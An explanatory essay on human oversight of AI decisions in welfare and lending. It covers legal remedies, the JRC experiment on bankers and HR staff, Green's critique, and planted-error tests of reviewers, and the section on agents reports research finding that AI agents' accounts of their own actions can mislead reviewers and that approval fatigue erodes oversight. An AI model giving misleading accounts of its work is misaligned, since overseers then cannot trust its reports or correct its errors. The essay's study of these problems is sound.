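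The Constitution also entitles people to due process, or fair procedures, before the government takes away certain benefits. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court ruled that welfare recipients must get a hearing before their payments stop. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it allowed the government to stop disability benefits before a full hearing. The Court weighed what the person could lose, the risk of error, how much another safeguard would reduce that risk, and the cost to the government. Someone who could show that an AI system often misread medical reports would therefore have a stronger case for human review before payments stop.

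People can also challenge many other federal decisions under the Administrative Procedure Act. A court can cancel a decision that is arbitrary or unlawful, but it usually sends the case back to the agency and cannot award damages under that law. Showing that the agency had skipped OMB's impact assessment would not normally help the woman, because OMB states in a footnote that its memorandum creates no rights for the public.

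Compensation is much harder to get because of sovereign immunity, the rule that people can sue the government for money only where a law allows it. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows some negligence claims, but excludes those based on officials' policy choices, such as how many reviewers to hire, and those about assessing or collecting taxes. A separate law lets taxpayers recover up to $100,000 when IRS staff negligently break the law during collection, but it doesn't cover mistakes in calculating the tax owed.

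In *Schweiker v. Chilicky* (1988), people who had wrongly lost disability benefits and later got them back sued the officials involved for the hardship in between. The Supreme Court refused to allow damages. So if the woman should have received $1,500 a month and wins after 14 months, she gets the $21,000 she was already owed. The mistake costs the agency only the expense of the appeal and perhaps her legal fees.

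Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan used an automated unemployment system to detect fraud and falsely accused tens of thousands of people. In 2022 the state's highest court let them seek damages under the Michigan constitution, and the state agreed to pay $20 million.

### Reasons and appeals that many firms do not owe

All this may well make public bodies look worse than they are. A federal agency generally has to give reasons when it refuses a request, and people can appeal many of its decisions. A landlord or employer can often reject someone without explaining why. A bank must give its main reasons for refusing a loan, but it does not have to offer the applicant a hearing before an independent judge.

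These appeals can also be effective. In recent years, administrative law judges have decided roughly half of disability hearings in the claimant's favour, partly because claimants bring new evidence. The judges can overturn a refusal whether or not AI helped to prepare it, so their hearings are formal human oversight through later review. A survey on AI governance may not count these hearings, just as it may not count physicians' signatures on prescriptions.

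However, an appeal takes months and, as with Robodebt, does little for people who don't appeal. Salahuddin and colleagues point out that agencies didn't design their appeals processes for decisions made with algorithms. A judge can read the medical report the AI system missed, but she may never learn that the system missed it, or that it made the same mistake with other claimants.

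## An experiment on professionals who oversee AI lending and hiring advice

Banks probably assign people in writing to review AI decisions more often than public bodies do, but that does not mean banks make better decisions. Nobody appears to have compared how many AI errors reviewers catch in the two sectors. The closest evidence comes from the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's in-house research service, which ran a large experiment on bankers and human resources (HR) staff.

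### How the experiment worked

In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), the JRC team of Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first needed applicants whose actual performance they knew. In February 2023 they had 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany do two tasks. In one, the applicants had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as they could. In the other, each received a loan of 100 points (worth €4.30), which grew to 300, and chose how much to repay. On average, applicants got 61 sums right and repaid 108 points.

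The researchers then trained AI models on these results to predict who would do well. The "fair" models used an applicant's age, education, income and interview score. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality. They strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans.

That summer, 705 bankers and 706 HR professionals from the same two countries each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Bankers earned whatever one of their chosen borrowers paid back, and HR staff earned points for each sum that one of their chosen workers got right. The researchers randomly assigned 460 participants to decide alone, 474 to receive the fair AI's grades and 477 to receive the generic AI's. Because the assignment was random, any large difference between the groups probably came from the advice rather than from who was in them. The researchers warned users of the generic AI that relying on it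 might lead them to discriminate.

### What the professionals did with the advice

| | Bankers: points repaid by chosen applicants | Bankers: if they had followed the AI | HR: sums by chosen applicants | HR: if they had followed the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 109.1 | – | 59.1 | – |
| Fair AI | 107.2 | 114.9 | 59.9 | 61.2 |
| Generic AI | 109.8 | 119.8 | 59.9 | 64.8 |

The advice did not improve the professionals' choices, which were about as good as picking applicants at random. Even when the AI most strongly preferred one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one.

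The JRC researchers found more algorithm aversion, in which people reject advice that would have helped them, than automation bias, in which people trust a machine too much. Automation bias is the more usual worry. The table may overstate how much the advice would have helped, since the models had learned from the same pool of applicants and the researchers did not test them on a separate group.

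The professionals mostly ignored the advice, but it still affected whom they chose. The researchers' estimates imply that, without AI, participants picked a woman over an otherwise similar man about 54% of the time. German participants picked an Italian over a similar German about 44% of the time, while Italians showed almost no preference. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared, but Germans still favoured Germans. The generic AI moved choices towards men and away from Italians. The conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, describes the result as discrimination against women, but one passage of the longer report says only that discrimination against men fell.

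So the overseers did not cancel out the generic AI's bias, and they added some of their own to the fair AI's advice. EU Policy Lab (2025), the JRC unit behind the study, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. That seems right for this kind of oversight, where a person sees a grade and may overrule it for any reason.

Bankers did not oversee the AI noticeably better than HR staff, although they reported relying on it a little less. Participants who said they had relied on the AI followed its recommendations no more often than the others did. People may therefore be poor judges of how they use AI advice, which is a reason for caution about surveys that ask organisations whether their staff review AI decisions.

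### What the interviews added

The researchers also interviewed 13 participants. They generally saw their job as representing their employer and put its interests above their own view of fairness. One finance professional said, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Most did not know whether their company had an organised way to prevent discrimination by AI. The interviewees also wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule an AI system, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well.

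A sample of thirteen volunteers can't show how common these views are. But if they are typical, a bank overseer who isn't told to look for unfair refusals will probably look for bad loans instead.

### What a short online task leaves out

The participants had no customer file to read, no one to phone and no manager who would review their work. A loan officer can ask why an applicant's income fell last year, while a participant could see only a few characteristics and the AI's grades. Loan officers also usually decide whether one applicant is good enough, rather than choosing between two. Real borrowers have a legal duty to repay, but the applicants in the experiment could keep all 300 points.

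People other than the loan officer can also catch discrimination at a bank. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), an interview study of 35 people connected to American financial services, covers engineers and lawyers who work on testing lending models for discrimination, as well as outside firms and regulators. The JRC experiment tested individual judgement without any of these other people, so it provides little evidence of how well a whole bank detects bias.

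The researchers paid participants for performance and not for fairness, which probably also affected the results. On average, a participant who knowingly followed the generic AI despite the warning would have earned more. Real lenders may face the same temptation, but they also face fines and lawsuits.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examines 41 such policies and argues that requiring a person to oversee a flawed system may make matters worse. His first objection is that people often cannot do what the policies expect of them. In 2025 he told the Financial Times that overseers have many cases to review on a tight schedule, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

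His other objection is that a duty of human oversight can make a bad system look acceptable. Suppose a welfare office wants to buy an agent that wrongly refuses one eligible applicant in ten. The public would probably object to letting it decide alone, so the office reassures people by promising that a caseworker must approve each refusal before it takes effect. If she has to rush through the files, she will miss many of the errors. When a newspaper finds one, the office and the supplier can both blame her because she made the final decision.

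Green would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that its proposed human oversight works, before the algorithm is used. The public would then have to review and approve that justification through a democratic process.

This would have helped to hold back Australia's Robodebt scheme, whose pilot had already shown signs of inaccurate debts. But the officials who misled the cabinet and the Ombudsman might have misled the public too. A full public review would also be excessive for an agent that only sorts incoming post, so a government would need to decide which systems are important enough to need one.

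### Replies in defence of human review

People do sometimes catch a machine's errors. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer calls about possible child neglect see a computer-generated risk score. A technical fault made some scores wrong, and Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that the staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones. The staff could compare the score with the caller's account and other records. By contrast, the physicians in Utah's prescription trial judged renewals on the information the AI had collected.

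Another argument for keeping a person involved is that some cases don't fit the rules. HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, concludes from a case study of credit lending that human judgement is indispensable, particularly in ambiguous cases. An experienced officer might know that a self-employed roofer earns little every January and nearly always catches up in spring. Her knowledge is a good reason to send her applications like the roofer's, but not to have her approve thousands of routine ones.

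The JRC researchers also want to keep human oversight. They recommend giving guidance on when to overrule the AI, reviewing the decisions people overrule, and monitoring final outcomes. Their proposals are fairly compatible with Green's, since both require the organisation to find out whether its reviewers help.

### Why agents are harder to review

The JRC's AI gave each applicant one overall grade, but an agent may take 20 steps before it produces a decision. If the agent gets each step right 99% of the time and errors are independent, about 18% of its cases will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99²⁰). A reviewer with three minutes per case has an average of nine seconds to check each step.

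Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that current agents weaken people's ability to oversee them. Agents produce plans, messages and actions faster than anyone can read them, and their accounts of what they did can be misleading. Users who repeatedly have to click "approve" develop approval fatigue and stop paying attention. They also get less practice at the work itself, so they may be least prepared when the agent fails at something difficult. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation.

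This argument draws largely on research on other kinds of automation, and there is less direct observation of people overseeing agents. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced software developers who use agents at work. The developers set limits before the agent started, planned the task with it, watched it work and reviewed the result. But they also took shortcuts, such as treating code as correct because it had passed its tests. A loan officer might similarly see "income verified" in an agent's summary and not open the payslip.

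These interviews show how some developers work but not how many errors they miss. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and all 17 were at least somewhat experienced with agents. Samir Passi co-wrote both papers, so they are not fully independent evidence.

The best evidence that reviewers lose skill comes from medicine and does not involve agents. A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found a type of growth called an adenoma 28% of the time before the AI was introduced and 22% afterwards. Other changes over the same period could explain some of the drop. Still, having loan officers assess some applications without the agent would be a sensible precaution for a bank.

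Mitchell and colleagues recommend similar measures. Developers could make an agent pause at important decisions and show the reviewer what she needs to know. Organisations could rotate reviewers, train them to notice their own fatigue and help them keep their skills.

### Testing a checkpoint with 100 known errors

An organisation can secretly add errors to measure whether its reviewers catch them. Airports do this by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans of real luggage.

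Suppose a welfare office requires a caseworker to check every refusal its AI agent proposes and correct any mistakes. A test team prepares 100 fictional applications that the agent wrongly refuses, and mixes them in with about 10,000 real ones over several weeks. The caseworkers know that such tests happen but not which files are fictional. The planted errors should be about as rare as real ones, because people spot things more easily when they see them often. At three minutes each, the extra files take only five hours to review.

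The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Error | Inserted | Caught and corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly income entered as annual income | 40 | 34 |
| A document the agent overlooked | 30 | 21 |
| Records taken from the wrong person at an earlier step | 30 | 7 |
| Total | 100 | 62 |

Caseworkers officially check every refusal, but they caught 62% of the inserted errors. With 100 test cases, the 95% confidence interval is about 52% to 71%, so the office can be fairly sure that its reviewers miss more than a quarter of errors like these. The last type of error would be the obvious one to address first. Caseworkers probably missed it because they could not see where the agent got its records, and telling them to be more careful would do little to fix that.

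The office also has to check how often caseworkers overturn correct decisions, since someone who overturned every refusal would score 100 out of 100. Suppose the agent proposes 2,000 refusals a day, of which 20 are wrong. Caseworkers who catch 62% of the errors fix about 12 a day. If they also overturn 1% of the 1,980 correct refusals, they create about 20 new errors a day. The office might still accept this if wrongly refusing a benefit does much more harm than wrongly paying one.

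In this test, the team can insert only the kinds of error it has thought of, and caseworkers may be able to tell fictional files from real ones. The team should therefore also have experts reassess a random sample of real decisions without seeing what the agent or the caseworker concluded. The JRC experiment included no known errors, so it can't be used to estimate what share of them bankers would catch.

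### What a count of formal controls can show

Suppose a bank with a written rule that staff must review AI advice catches 40 of 100 known errors, while a welfare office with no written policy on AI catches 60 because its caseworkers read each file before signing. If both sets of errors were similar and randomly sampled, the difference would be too large to attribute to chance. A survey that counted written rules would still rank the bank above the welfare office.

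Such a survey would correctly show that the bank had made someone responsible. That has some value, because if a test goes badly at the welfare office, nobody may have the job of fixing the problem. A count can also show that a stop control is missing, which even a highly skilled reviewer can't make up for.

A count of formal controls doesn't distinguish a careful review from an insurer's physician signing refusals in seconds. If nearly every bank has a written duty of oversight, the count can't separate good banks from bad ones either. A more useful survey would ask when an organisation last tested its reviewers, how many errors they caught and how many correct decisions they overturned. Banks also have a financial reason to find out, since reviewers can cost more than the AI they check.
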